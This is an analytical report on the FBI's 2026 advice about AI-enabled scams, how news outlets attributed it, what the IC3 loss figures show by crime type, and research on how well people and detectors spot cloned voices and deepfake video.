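# The FBI's June 2026 advice on AI scams and how well it fits the reported losses

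## What the FBI said in June 2026 and where the advice comes from

In June 2026 several news outlets reported that Americans had lost nearly $900 million in one year to scams that use artificial intelligence (AI). The outlets also gave advice on avoiding these scams, which they credited wholly or partly to the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI). The advice is to doubt any urgent demand for payment, check through official channels who is really calling or writing, limit the voice recordings and video you post publicly, and report any losses quickly to your bank and the FBI.

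The FBI collects reports of online crime through its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), where anyone can file a complaint online. IC3 receives nearly 3,000 complaints a day, which it analyzes and may refer to federal, state, local or foreign police. It also uses them to spot new kinds of fraud and, according to the FBI's brochure on IC3, publishes its findings as public service announcements (PSAs) and industry alerts. A PSA is a warning to the public with a number that encodes its release date. For example, I-120324-PSA came out on 3 December 2024. The numbering is relevant because one outlet described the June advice as a PSA.

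Most of these scams are old, but AI changes the material scammers use. Generative AI is software that learns from examples and produces new text, pictures, sound or video that resemble them. Voice cloning uses a recording of someone to generate speech that sounds like them, saying whatever words the operator supplies. A few seconds of audio from a Facebook or Instagram clip can be enough, according to Erin West, founder of the anti-scam group Operation Shamrock, quoted in The Independent's *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-generated scams last year* (2026). A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Generated text gets less attention than either, but a scammer can use it to fill hundreds of fake profiles, write to many people at once, or remove the bad grammar that used to give foreign fraudsters away.

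### From the annual report to the headlines

The dollar figure comes from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), better known as the 2025 Internet Crime Report, which the bureau released on 6 April 2026. The FBI has published these reports for about 25 years, but the section on AI was new, so The Independent's description of the report as the first of its kind is slightly imprecise. In that section, the FBI counted 22,364 complaints that referred to AI, with $893 million in reported losses. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, the FBI argued there that people have manipulated audio and video for decades, but that good tools are now widely available and their output is getting harder to detect.

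Some of the June advice was already in the FBI's April material. The April press release, which a local provider's site reprinted as *FBI releases annual internet crime complaint report*, urged everyone to "Take a Beat" by resisting pressure to act quickly and assessing the situation before handing over money or personal information. It also asked victims to contact their local FBI office or file with IC3 as soon as possible, but it contained no advice on checking a caller's identity. In the report's introduction, Jose Perez, the operations director of the FBI's criminal and cyber branch, urged readers to be careful with their "social media footprint", a phrase quoted in Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026). This is much vaguer than a warning about voice recordings.

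The next source in the chain is a Wall Street Journal article for which the newspaper spoke to Michael Machtinger, deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division. It almost certainly dates from May. *FBI's 2025 Internet Crime Report*, a short post by the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), linked to a Journal article, and a reader complained about the paywall on 27 May. Two days later another reader quoted a remark by Jake Braun, of the University of Chicago, that The Independent later credited to the Journal. If the link and the quotation belong to the same article, as seems likely, it was out by 27 May.

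The June coverage included two remarks by Machtinger. The first was that fraudulent messages made with AI "can look very official and very legitimate to even the most trained individuals". The second was that filing a complaint could help the victim and keep many other people from falling for something similar, which directly supports the fourth part of the advice. Neither remark includes the advice to pause, verify or post less, but the first gives a reason for it, because if trained people cannot see the difference, an ordinary person needs some defense other than looking harder.

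### Who credited whom

The Independent's story of 6 June attributed one of its four recommendations to the FBI, that a demand for immediate money is a good time to "pause and verify". It attributed the suggestion to share less online to Navy Federal Credit Union, a lender that had published its own guidance on AI scams earlier in the year. It gave no source for the other two, which were to call a government agency directly if someone claims to be from it, and to notify the bank and IC3 after a suspected scam. Machtinger's remark about reporting followed the advice to notify the bank and IC3.

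Sohail (2026) relayed the story for the technology site Wccftech the same day in *Scammers Are Weaponizing AI For Their Nefarious Goals* and kept both credits. But Sohail applied Machtinger's remark about convincing messages to voice impersonation, although Machtinger had spoken of AI-created communications in general. Sohail also suggested asking a caller who claims to be a daughter a question that only the real daughter could answer, and did not credit that tip to anyone.

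The attribution of the advice changed again on 8 June, when the security company Malwarebytes covered the figures. Its article, *Americans lost nearly $900 million to AI-powered scams, FBI says* (2026), attributed identity checks to "the FBI and financial institutions" and the other three recommendations to "government agencies and financial institutions", without naming any. Navy Federal may well be one of the institutions. The article also described government impersonation as one of "their biggest concerns", apparently meaning the FBI and the banks, and said these scams had grown from crude calls about gift cards into operations with spoofed caller ID, stolen logos and AI-generated officials. The FBI does have reason for concern, with more than 32,000 complaints about such schemes in 2025, up from around 17,000 the year before. But the description of how the scams had grown came from a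 private analyst, and closely follows what Judson Dressler, of the cyber risk company Resilience, had told the Wall Street Journal.

On 16 June the technology news site UNILAD Tech attributed the same three recommendations to the FBI and wrote that the bureau had "issued a PSA". Within ten days, outlets had attributed the advice to post less to increasingly authoritative sources, first a credit union, then unnamed agencies and banks, and then the FBI. The outlets may not have copied one another in that order, since several of them could have worked from the Journal.

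### The missing announcement

No FBI announcement on AI scams from June 2026 has been found, though IC3 issued other warnings that month. The closest in date and subject to UNILAD Tech's article is the FBI's *Scammers Use Couriers to Collect Cash in Cryptocurrency Investment Scams* (2026), numbered I-061526-PSA and published on 15 June. It describes people, usually older, who have put money into a fake cryptocurrency platform and then hand cash to a courier whom the scammers send to their door. Its tips overlap with the June advice on verifying a stranger's identity through third parties and reporting to IC3. But it is unlikely to be the source of that advice, because it doesn't mention AI and has no tip about urgent demands or about posted voice and video.

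The other June warnings fit even less well. PremierePC, an IT firm in South Carolina, republishes IC3's alerts, and its *FBI IC3 security briefs* lists 17 titles going back to the courier announcement. It dates *Protect Your Property from Illegal Sales Through Parcel Owner Impersonation* (2026) to 16 June, the day of UNILAD Tech's article. *Cyber Criminals Redirecting Users to Fraudulent Websites with Malicious Traffic Distribution Systems* (2026) followed on 18 June, and *Russian Intelligence Services Continue to Target Commercial Messaging Applications* (2026) on 26 June. The FBI also keeps a separate list of alerts for industry, which had two items for 2026 by September, neither about AI scams.

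PremierePC's copy does not cover 1 to 14 June. The FBI could have issued a PSA in those two weeks, but that is unlikely. The Independent and Malwarebytes both wrote about FBI advice on AI scams during that period and would probably have quoted a new official warning. Both relied instead on the annual report and on Machtinger's comments to the Journal. The Independent mentioned that the FBI had expanded the resources on IC3's website, but it named no announcement.

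The FBI's usual practice supports the same conclusion. When the bureau revises a warning, it gives the new version a number and names the old one. On 20 July 2026, it updated a 2025 announcement about criminals who pose as IC3 staff, adding that they now use AI-generated videos. *FBI renews warning on AI-generated deepfakes impersonating law enforcement*, a note to clients from the law firm McDonald Hopkins, gives the update's number as I-072026-PSA and identifies the people in the fake videos as senior FBI officials. In September, the bureau used the same format for *Scammers Impersonating Law Enforcement and Government Officials in Fraud Schemes* (2026), which updated a warning from March 2022. No comparable notice has turned up for the June advice.

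The most likely explanation is that UNILAD Tech used "PSA" loosely, for FBI advice circulating in the press. There was plenty of official advice at the time. From 15 to 26 June, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) led a campaign with the Justice Department and others about things that real government offices and businesses will "Never Ever" do.

### The announcement of December 2024

Most of the advice nonetheless comes from the FBI, though much of it is 18 months older than the headlines. On 3 December 2024 the FBI published *Criminals Use Generative Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate Financial Fraud* (I-120324-PSA). It wrote that generative AI lets criminals deceive people on a larger scale with less time and effort, and can correct the human errors that might otherwise warn a victim. Because AI-generated content can be hard to identify, the FBI gave examples of how criminals use it so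 that the public would know what to look out for.

Of the 17 examples, five involve text, such as translated messages without grammatical mistakes, or chatbots on fraudulent websites that prompt visitors to click on malicious links. Seven involve still images, such as profile photos, forged identity documents, and disaster pictures used to solicit money for fake charities. Two involve voice, one a short clip of a relative in a crisis who needs money at once and the other impersonation of an account holder to get into a bank account. The last three involve video, including live calls with a supposed company executive or police officer, and clips that a scammer sends to "prove" that an online contact is a real person. Voice and video dominate the June coverage but make up only five of the 17 examples. The count doesn't measure money lost, but it does show that most of these methods would be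 unaffected if everyone stopped posting recordings of themselves.

After the examples, the FBI gave seven tips and asked people to report scams. The table compares these with the April 2026 press release and the advice in the June coverage.

| Advice | December 2024 announcement | April 2026 release | June 2026 coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt urgent demands for money | No separate tip | "Take a Beat"; resist pressure to act quickly | Yes |
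| Verify identity | Hang up, look up the organization's number, call it | No | Yes, through official channels |
| Limit what one posts | Limit images and voice; make accounts private; restrict followers | No | Yes, for public voice and video |
| Report | To IC3 | To IC3 or a local FBI office | To the bank and IC3, quickly |
| Agree on a secret word with family | Yes | No | No |
| Look for flaws in images and video | Yes | No | No |
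| Listen to tone and word choice | Yes | No | No |
| Share no sensitive information with people met only online or by phone | Yes | Only a general caution about personal information | No |
| Send no money or other assets to strangers or to people met only online or by phone | Yes | No | No |

Three of the four June recommendations are therefore old. UNILAD Tech was right in substance to credit the FBI with the advice to post less, even though The Independent had taken it from a credit union. The June version in Malwarebytes is narrower than the FBI's 2024 advice, however. It covers only voice and video that people share publicly, while the 2024 advice also covered photographs and told people to restrict who could follow them. The advice on checking identity also lost detail. The FBI had described a procedure in which, importantly, people look up the number themselves instead of relying on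 the caller. Malwarebytes shortened this to "official contact channels".

Between the two dates, the FBI applied the same caution to a narrower case. U.S. Courts' *FBI Public Service Announcement* (2025), a June 2025 notice, passed on a warning about text messages and AI-generated voice messages from people posing as senior US officials. It advised recipients not to assume that such a message is legitimate.

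The advice about urgency is new. In 2024 the FBI mentioned urgency only in an example of a relative asking for immediate help, not as a separate warning sign. By April 2026 it was the bureau's main message. Malwarebytes added that people should be especially skeptical of demands involving cryptocurrency or gift cards, which the FBI had also singled out in 2024. The instruction to tell the bank was not in the 2024 announcement, but the IC3 brochure already advises victims to contact their financial institutions to safeguard their accounts.

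The outlets left five tips out of the June lists, but nothing suggests that the FBI has withdrawn any of them. Omitting the two about spotting a fake by eye or ear is consistent with Machtinger's comment that AI-made messages can look legitimate even to trained people. The omission of the secret word is harder to explain, because that tip does not depend on spotting a fake.

The most serious loss from the June advice is probably the tips about people one has met only online or by phone. In December 2024 the FBI told readers never to send such people money, gift cards or cryptocurrency, which would rule out even a first payment to a friendly stranger who had spent weeks winning their trust. In the June version, the reason for suspicion is urgency. Someone who had read only that version might pay the stranger, because a scammer that patient has no need to rush anybody.

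## Which scams caused the $893 million in losses

Investment fraud accounted for $632 million of the $893 million in AI-related losses, or 71%. Distress scams, in which a caller imitates a relative who needs money at once, accounted for a little over $5 million, or about 0.6%. These figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* and depend heavily on what victims happened to write in their complaints.

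### How a complaint gets the AI label

IC3 assigns each complaint one of 26 crime types, such as investment, extortion or the catch-all "Other". Analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and may set the crime type and adjust the loss.

In addition to a crime type, IC3 can give a complaint any of three labels, which it calls descriptors: cryptocurrency, crimes against children, and AI related. If someone loses $50,000 in bitcoin to a fake investment platform and mentions AI, IC3 counts the loss under investment and again in both the cryptocurrency and AI totals. The $893 million is part of the $20.877 billion in losses that people reported to IC3 in 2025, and it overlaps with the report's other totals.

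In Appendix B, the FBI defines a complaint as "AI Related" if the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence (AI)". This is looser than its general definition of a descriptor, which concerns "the medium or tool used to facilitate crime" and so would require the criminal to have used AI. A complaint can therefore count as "AI Related" just because the complainant mentioned AI.

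In practice, the bureau seems to use the looser test. According to Shadow AI Watch, a site about AI governance, the bureau told the technology site The Register that it identifies these complaints from "the complainants' statements and keywords they may use".

So the label can cover complaints that merely mention AI. Suppose someone sends money to a website that promises to double it with an "AI trading bot". The bot doesn't exist, and the people behind the site may never have used AI, but the victim will almost certainly write "AI" in the complaint. Neither Appendix B nor Appendix C excludes this case, or that of a customer who paid for an AI app and never got it, or that of a victim who suspects AI without evidence.

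Some of the coverage described the AI connection as more certain than the FBI did. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* called the $632 million "confirmed" AI-assisted fraud, and Shadow AI Watch used the same word. The FBI wrote of a "reported" AI connection in investment scams and a "likely" one in romance scams.

The FBI does not estimate how many complaints mention AI without describing an AI scam, but its figure for intellectual property crime looks suspicious. In that category, which includes copyright and counterfeiting, 63 AI-related complaints account for $10.1 million, or 38% of all reported losses. The AI-related share is no higher than 8% for any other crime type. Some of these complainants may be authors or companies accusing an AI developer of copying their work, which would not be an AI scam in the usual sense. That is a guess, and one or two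 very large claims could have produced the figure.

### Losses by crime type

The table's last column compares AI-related losses with all losses people reported under the same crime type, whether or not they mentioned AI. The shares and averages are calculated from the FBI's figures.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of AI-related losses | Average loss | Share of all losses of this type |
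|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 70.7% | $145,097 | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 3.4% | $224,123 | 1.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | $19.5 million | 2.2% | $33,897 | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance, including distress scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.1% | $30,418 | 2.0% |
| Personal data breach | 1,204 | $18.8 million | 2.1% | $15,588 | 1.4% |
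| Employment | 691 | $12.6 million | 1.4% | $18,162 | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.8% | $27,160 | 0.9% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | $2.9 million | 0.3% | $1,667 | 2.4% |
| The other 18 types | 3,886 | $56.4 million | 6.3% | $14,524 | 1.9% |
| In no crime-type row | 8,868 | $94.8 million | 10.6% | $10,689 | 16.3% |
| Total | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 100% | $39,946 | 4.3% |

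Investment fraud caused about 20 times the losses of the next-largest category. According to the FBI, scammers use AI to run thousands of conversations that look different to each target, and to make videos in which celebrities or executives appear to endorse an investment club. The victim then pays into a platform that shows false profits. Investment fraud also caused the largest losses in the FTC's separate data, $7.9 billion in 2025, according to AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. That figure includes scams that did not involve AI.

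Business email compromise (BEC) is a distant second. In BEC, someone posing as an executive, colleague or supplier tricks a business into sending a payment. The FBI wrote that chatbots can quickly produce official-sounding emails that appear to come from a company's chief executive, and that criminals also use cloned voices to request wire transfers. Only 135 BEC complaints mentioned AI, but they had the highest average loss in the table.

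BEC, tech support, romance and government impersonation scams together account for $75.8 million, or 8.5% of the AI-related losses. In all four, the scammer typically pretends to be a particular person, a partner or a representative of a trusted organization. Most people would recognize these scams from warnings about fake voices and faces, but their combined losses are less than an eighth of the investment losses.

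The figure for distress scams is less precise than the others. IC3 counts them under confidence and romance fraud, and the FBI wrote only that victims claimed losses of more than $5 million, without making clear whether all of those complaints mentioned AI. If they all did, distress scams account for about a quarter of the AI-related losses in that category and about 0.6% of all AI-related losses. If not, both shares are smaller.

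The 691 complaints in the employment row probably include two different crimes. In its section on AI, the FBI described job applicants who disguise their voices in online interviews, usually to get into a company's computer network. This deceives the employer and tends to cause little direct loss of money. But the FBI's definition of employment fraud covers people who think they have been hired and lose money as a result.

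Extortion ranks second by number of complaints, with 1,764, but accounts for less than $3 million in losses. Harassment and stalking account for 763 complaints and $1.4 million. Another 214 AI-related complaints, which may overlap with those, are labeled as sexual abuse or exploitation of children, and their losses total $9,866. Dollar losses are a poor measure of harm in these cases, which will rank near the bottom by money however serious they are.

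### Averages and older victims

The average AI-related complaint reported a loss of $39,946, nearly twice the $20,699 average for all complaints to IC3. Most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, so it doesn't show that AI makes a scam twice as lucrative. Investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI, makes up 19% of AI-related complaints but only 7% of all complaints.

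AI-related complaints that appear under a crime type involved $799 million in losses. If each had involved the average loss for its type, the total would have been about $667 million. By this estimate, after accounting for the mix of crime types, losses per complaint were around 20% higher for AI-related complaints than for complaints in general, rather than 100% higher.

Even the 20% difference is weak evidence that AI raises losses, because it doesn't hold across crime types. AI-related investment complaints averaged $145,097 in losses, compared with $118,500 for all investment complaints, but AI-related tech support and romance scams averaged smaller losses than those scams did overall. People who lose more money may also write longer, more detailed complaints, which would be more likely to include the word "AI".

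None of these averages describes a typical victim. The FBI gives no medians, but it reports that 12,444 of the 201,266 complainants aged 60 or over (6%) lost more than $100,000. A fairly small number of very large losses pulls up the average loss for everyone in that age group, which was about $38,500. The same is probably true of AI-related complaints.

People aged 60 or over filed 3,143 of the AI-related complaints (14%) and bore $352.5 million of the losses (39%). Their average loss was about $112,000, compared with about $28,000 for everyone else. The second group includes people who gave no age, since IC3 doesn't require one, so the true shares for older people could be somewhat higher.

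Older people file 20% of all complaints but only 14% of AI-related ones, while their share of the losses is about the same in both groups (37% and 39%). Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older victims may be less likely to recognize AI or mention it. The FBI's figures can't separate these explanations, and the bureau does not break down older people's AI-related losses by crime type.

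### Two mismatches in the tables

The crime-type rows add up to 13,496 complaints and $798.6 million in losses, which leaves 8,868 complaints (40% of the total) and $94.8 million (11%) unaccounted for. All 26 crime types appear, including "Other", so a missing category does not explain the gap. The tables for all complaints, not just those involving AI, also have a gap. About 240,000 of the 1,008,597 complaints and about $582 million in losses appear under no crime type.

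The appendices explain this only in part. If analysts review complaints only "as appropriate", some complaints may never receive a crime type. The low average loss in the unaccounted-for group would fit this, since analysts have more reason to look at large losses than small ones. But Appendix B says a descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected a crime type, so every AI-related complaint should have one. The FBI may have found some of the complaints later with a keyword search, which need not follow the same rule.

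Investment fraud accounts for most of the losses however the missing $94.8 million is divided. Its share is 71% if none of that money came from investment fraud and 81% if all of it did.

The FBI's figures for complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency also don't match. Its AI tables show 7,623 such complaints, with losses of $658.7 million, while its cryptocurrency tables show 8,712, with losses of $741.6 million.

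Such differences can arise because the statistics are an assessment at a point in time and may change, according to Appendix C. The FBI may have drawn up the two sets of tables on different days. Another possibility is that the AI tables left out cryptocurrency complaints with no crime type while the cryptocurrency tables included them. In that case, the $82.9 million difference would be part of the missing $94.8 million, and both mismatches would have the same cause. This is consistent with the figures, but the FBI does not confirm it.

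Cryptocurrency was involved in 74% or 83% of AI-related losses, depending on the count. Even at the lower percentage, only $234.6 million in losses did not involve cryptocurrency, so at least $397 million of the $632 million in AI-related investment losses must have involved it.

### Whether the count is too low or too high

Most commentators treat the $893 million as an underestimate. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026), an article for security professionals, called it "a floor", and the FBI told The Register that the number could be higher. The figure could leave out losses because some victims report a scam without realizing that AI played a part, and many never report it at all.

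The FBI noted in 2024 that AI corrects scammers' mistakes, and it is hard for victims to notice when this happens. Someone who has spent weeks exchanging well-written messages with a stranger usually can't tell whether a person or a program wrote them.

The point is more convincing than the FBI's evidence for it. The FBI compared the $632 million in AI-related investment losses with the more than $8 billion in all investment losses, and wrote that the difference demonstrates many victims do not realize how far AI may be involved. Shadow AI Watch made the same argument about BEC, where the figures are $30 million and $3 billion. But the difference would be just as large if most of these scams used little or no AI. The same FBI report describes cryptocurrency investment scams as largely the work of criminal groups in Southeast Asia that force trafficked people to run them. Groups with that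 much forced labor can carry on many conversations without a chatbot. Many of the workers probably do use AI tools, but the complaints can't show how many.

Victims probably miss AI more often in scams conducted entirely in text than in calls that imitate a relative. A grandmother who pays a caller and then reaches her real grandson learns that the voice was not his, so she may well suspect AI, even if the caller was only a good mimic or the line was bad. A victim who saw only text has no similar clue. If this is right, the count misses more of the AI in investment, romance and email fraud than in distress scams. The $5 million figure for distress scams may therefore be more accurate than the others, at least for the people who report.

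There is better evidence that many victims never report. Cynthia Kaiser, a deputy assistant director of the FBI's Cyber Division, said the bureau's 2024 total of $16.6 billion was "almost certainly underreported", according to the cybersecurity news site teiss. The most specific estimate is in *The Scam Economy* (2026), by the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America. The group started from a 2017 Bureau of Justice Statistics survey, in which only about 14% of financial fraud victims had reported the fraud to law enforcement. It therefore multiplied IC3's figures by 7.1 (1 divided by 0.14), which turns the $893 million into $6.3 billion and IC3's total of $20.877 billion into $148.2 billion.

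The $6.3 billion is best treated as an illustration. The 14% is the share of victims who report, not the share of dollars lost. People who lose their retirement savings may be more likely to report than people who lose $50, and if they are, the multiplier is too high. The survey also predates today's voice cloning and chatbots, and the group applied its result equally to every crime type, including BEC, where the victim is often a company. The multiplier doesn't correct mislabeled complaints either, so a complaint about a trading bot that didn't exist counts 7.1 times.

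The Consumer Federation of America considers its multiplier conservative because some studies have found reporting rates of 4% to 5%, which would imply a multiplier of 20 to 25. An Associated Press and FRONTLINE investigation, published in Fortune as *'What a fool I was'* (2026), cited estimates of all scam losses that are much higher than the federation's, at more than $500 billion a year.

The $893 million is a floor only if the count misses more losses than it wrongly includes, which it probably does. Even if half of the $893 million came from complaints that merely mentioned AI, the true total would still be higher as long as victims of real AI scams reported less than half of their losses, which seems likely given the survey. But the FBI has not published a check of a sample of the complaints to see how many describe a scam that really used AI. The figure also can't be compared with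 2023 or 2024, because IC3 did not record the AI label in those years.

Headlines about what Americans lost are also slightly inaccurate, because IC3 accepts complaints from abroad. People in more than 200 countries accounted for almost $1.6 billion of its 2025 total, but the FBI does not say how much of the AI-related figure was theirs.

The ranking of the scams is more reliable than the total. BEC would overtake investment fraud in AI-related losses only if more than 95% of investment fraud's $632 million came from complaints that IC3 had labeled by mistake. Even if AI played a part in every crime reported to IC3 in 2025, investment fraud would still come first, with $8.6 billion of the $20.877 billion in losses. But its share would fall from 71% to 41%, while the combined share of BEC, tech support, romance and government impersonation scams would rise from 8.5% to 33%. Scams that rely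 on impersonation could therefore matter much more than the AI tables show.

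## Recognizing a scam when the voice or video is convincing

The June 2026 coverage left out the FBI's tips on spotting a fake by eye or ear, but the bureau still publishes them. The simplest version is *Deepfake Media Scams*, an infographic the FBI made with the American Bankers Association's foundation. Its warning signs are blurry or distorted faces, too much or too little blinking, unrealistic hair and teeth, sound out of sync with the picture, a flat or unnatural voice, and odd shadows or lighting.

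The FBI's December 2024 announcement gives a longer list of signs for images and video, adding distorted hands and feet, unrealistic glasses or jewelry, watermarks, lag and unrealistic movements. Its only tip for recognizing a cloned voice by ear is to listen closely to tone and word choice. The FBI repeated all this in its May 2025 warning about people posing as senior US officials, but partly undercut its own advice. It told people to listen for differences between a real contact and a cloned voice because the two "can sound nearly identical", and added that AI-generated content is often difficult to identify.

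No experiment seems to have tested either list as a whole, but researchers have tested several of the signs on them and measured how well people do without a list.

### Cloned voices

Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned the voices of 220 people in the US from only two recordings each. They used ElevenLabs, a commercial service that costs as little as $5 a month. Three hundred listeners then heard single clips, typically a few seconds long, and judged whether each was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices, which is only somewhat better than the 50% expected from guessing.

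A second group of 304 listeners heard pairs of clips and judged whether the same person was speaking. Nobody told them that some voices might be artificial, which makes their task closer to that of someone answering a scam call. They took a clone for the real speaker about 80% of the time. The median listener mistook two different people with similar voices for the same person only 11% of the time, so the listeners weren't just answering yes to every pair.

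*VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger and newer experiment, collected judgments from 1,290 listeners on recordings of 100 public figures. The listeners accepted a clone as the same speaker 59% of the time and a second real recording of the speaker 69% of the time. Matching an unfamiliar voice across two recordings is hard even when both are real, so the 59% figure alone overstates how well listeners detect clones.

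In about four-fifths of those judgments, the listener could not name the speaker. In distress scams, by contrast, the caller imitates someone the victim knows well. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* raised the possibility that a clone good enough to fool strangers would be less convincing to someone who knows the original voice well, such as a partner or friend. There is little evidence on this, but in an experiment described in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026), participants recognized the cloned voice of a professor they knew as a clone in only 37% of cases. People know a daughter's voice much better than a professor's, though, so the question remains open for close relatives.

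The same paper reviewed earlier studies, and in a large share of them accuracy on voice clones was between 60% and 80%. For example, the 529 listeners in *Warning* (Mai, Bray and colleagues, 2023) detected 73% of the artificial speech, and hearing examples of fakes beforehand helped only slightly.

None of those experiments used scam scripts. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 participants on 16 clips based on bank, tax, lottery and prize scams. Half the clips had generic AI voices and half had human speakers reading the same scripts. Participants were right 37.5% of the time, which the paper describes as worse than chance. That is misleading because participants could also answer "unsure", which the researchers counted as wrong. A fairer summary is that participants labelled human voices as AI about as often as they correctly identified AI voices.

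The accuracy figure is shaky because the study had only 22 participants, but the cues they listened for are more useful. Many treated a flat voice as a sign of AI, as the FBI's infographic suggests, and so misjudged several monotone human recordings. A real relative who is exhausted or in shock may well sound flat too. Many participants also took pauses and filler words such as "um" as proof of a human, but the researchers had written those into the scripts for both the human and AI voices.

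Barrington and colleagues found that listeners often relied on background noise, but doing so had no measurable connection with accuracy. The worst performers relied on breathing more than the best did. Speech pace and accent seemed more promising. Listeners also did better with longer, unscripted speech, so the researchers suggested asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions. This could help, but it also keeps the victim on the line with someone who may be good at applying pressure.

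### Generated faces and video

Much of the FBI's list is out of date for still pictures. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 500 generated faces, 100 from each of five generators, and recorded every visible flaw. In the three oldest generators (2020 to 2023), more than half of the faces with earrings had a mismatched pair, and bad teeth were fairly common in two of them. In the 100 images from OpenAI's generator of August 2025, the annotators found no bad teeth, eyes, glasses or earrings, and no unnatural lighting. But more than half of those images looked too perfect, and some had overly smooth hair or oddly simple backgrounds. Of these three signs, only unrealistic hair is on either FBI list.

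This did not make the newer images harder to catch. Before any training, the study's 524 participants judged single pictures correctly 75% to 82% of the time when the fakes came from OpenAI's generator, but only 57% or 58% of the time when they came from the oldest generator. Apparently an idealized look is easier to notice than a local defect in an otherwise ordinary face.

The researchers then tried two kinds of training. A general lesson on flaws from all five generators barely raised accuracy on OpenAI's images, from 75.1% to 75.7%, and made participants in three of the five groups more likely to call real photographs fake. A lesson on the flaws of one generator raised accuracy on OpenAI's images from 82.0% to 93.9%, and a follow-up five months later found no significant decline.

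The FBI's lists resemble the general lesson, since they combine flaws from many kinds of software. Someone looking at a stranger's profile photo doesn't know which generator produced it, so they can't choose the lesson that matches it. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, considered training on specific flaws largely ineffective and proposed using people's overall impressions of a face instead. This fits the finding about images that look too perfect.

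Fakes are harder to recognize in video. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 people, mostly students at technical universities, watched five-second clips of one person speaking. Some clips were real, and the others came from seven recent AI generators. Viewers identified 52.6% of the AI clips and correctly accepted 76.0% of the real ones. Watching these clips is similar to seeing a fake endorsement in an investment scam.

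Detection rates varied widely between generators. Viewers identified about three-quarters of the Grok Imagine 1.0 clips as fake, but only 25.2% of the clips that LTX 2.3, an open-source program, made by animating a frame of real footage. They also called 24.0% of the real clips fake, so these LTX clips were about as believable as genuine video. A fast version of LTX 2.3 made each of them in about three minutes on a single high-end chip.

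The clips were silent, so viewers couldn't check whether the lips matched the words, and five seconds is too short to learn much from blinking. People might do better with longer clips and sound. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants correctly identified 72% of fake videos and 79% of real ones, though easier fakes could also explain the better results.

Older people may do worse than these samples suggest. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, participants aged 18 to 24 detected generated faces better than every older group did, but Barrington and colleagues found that age had no effect on detecting cloned voices. Skill with faces may not carry over to voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) found that people did better than chance at detecting both but, as the title indicates,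 not through a single general ability.

### Believing a fake and doubting a real call

A person can believe a fake and lose a lot of money, or doubt a real call, photograph or video and perhaps ignore a relative who needs help. A single accuracy figure doesn't show how often each mistake occurs. Someone who called everything fake would catch every scam, but their judgment would be useless because they would also reject everything real.

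The two rates together determine how much a person's verdict is worth. If someone decides that a voice is fake, the odds that it really is fake change as follows:

odds afterward = odds beforehand × (share of fakes called fake ÷ share of real items called fake)

The last column of the table shows how much a verdict of "fake" multiplies the odds that a clip is fake, calculated from each study's results. A value of 1 would mean that the verdict carries no information.

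| Study | Judgment | Fakes doubted | Real items doubted | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Is this voice real or AI? | 60.8% | 32.6% | 1.9 |
| Tang and Groh | Is this the same speaker? | 41% | 31% | 1.3 |
| Shykula and colleagues, all generators | Is this silent video real? | 52.6% | 24.0% | 2.2 |
| Shykula and colleagues, hardest generator | Is this silent video real? | 25.2% | 24.0% | 1.05 |
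| *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* | Is this video real? | 72% | 21% | 3.4 |

Suppose that 1,000 people get a call in which a relative's voice asks for money, and that 10 of the calls use a cloned voice. If everyone judges as well as the listeners in the first row, they will catch about 6 of the 10 clones and believe the other 4. They will also doubt about 323 of the 990 real relatives. Only about 6 of the 329 callers they suspect will be scammers, so a suspicious-sounding voice raises the chance of a scam from 1% to only 1.8%.

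Clones may be much more common among calls that demand cash within the hour. If 500 of the 1,000 calls were fake, people would be right 65% of the time when they judged a call to be fake. But they would believe 196 clones and 337 real relatives, so 37% of the callers they trusted would be scammers. The sound of the voice is a poor basis for deciding to pay, whether clones are rare or common.

The listeners in the first row knew they were supposed to look for AI voices. A person who answers the phone usually isn't thinking about that, so they would probably doubt fewer real relatives but also catch fewer clones. The effect of doubting a real relative depends on what the person does next. Calling the relative back takes a few minutes, while refusing to help could do real harm.

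### Automatic detectors

Software has similar trouble with new fakes. Shykula and colleagues ran nine research detectors on their videos and reported each one's equal error rate, which is the error rate when the threshold is set so that the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags among real videos. A coin flip would have a rate of 50%. The nine detectors had rates of 12% to 32% on an older collection of fakes and 36% to 56% on the new videos. At 36%, a verdict of "fake" multiplies the odds that a video is fake by about 1.8, slightly less than the listeners' verdicts did for cloned voices.

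The test is not fully independent, because two of the researchers had helped build three of the nine detectors, including the one that did best. This is less worrying because the results were poor. Much of the problem was old training data, since all nine detectors were trained on a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. Retraining the best detector on videos from one newer generator made it very good at catching fakes from three of the four commercial generators. But retraining it on videos from either of two other generators left its average score about the same or lowered it.

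Software might be useful as a second check because detectors and people fail on different material. The LTX clips that viewers found most convincing were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify.

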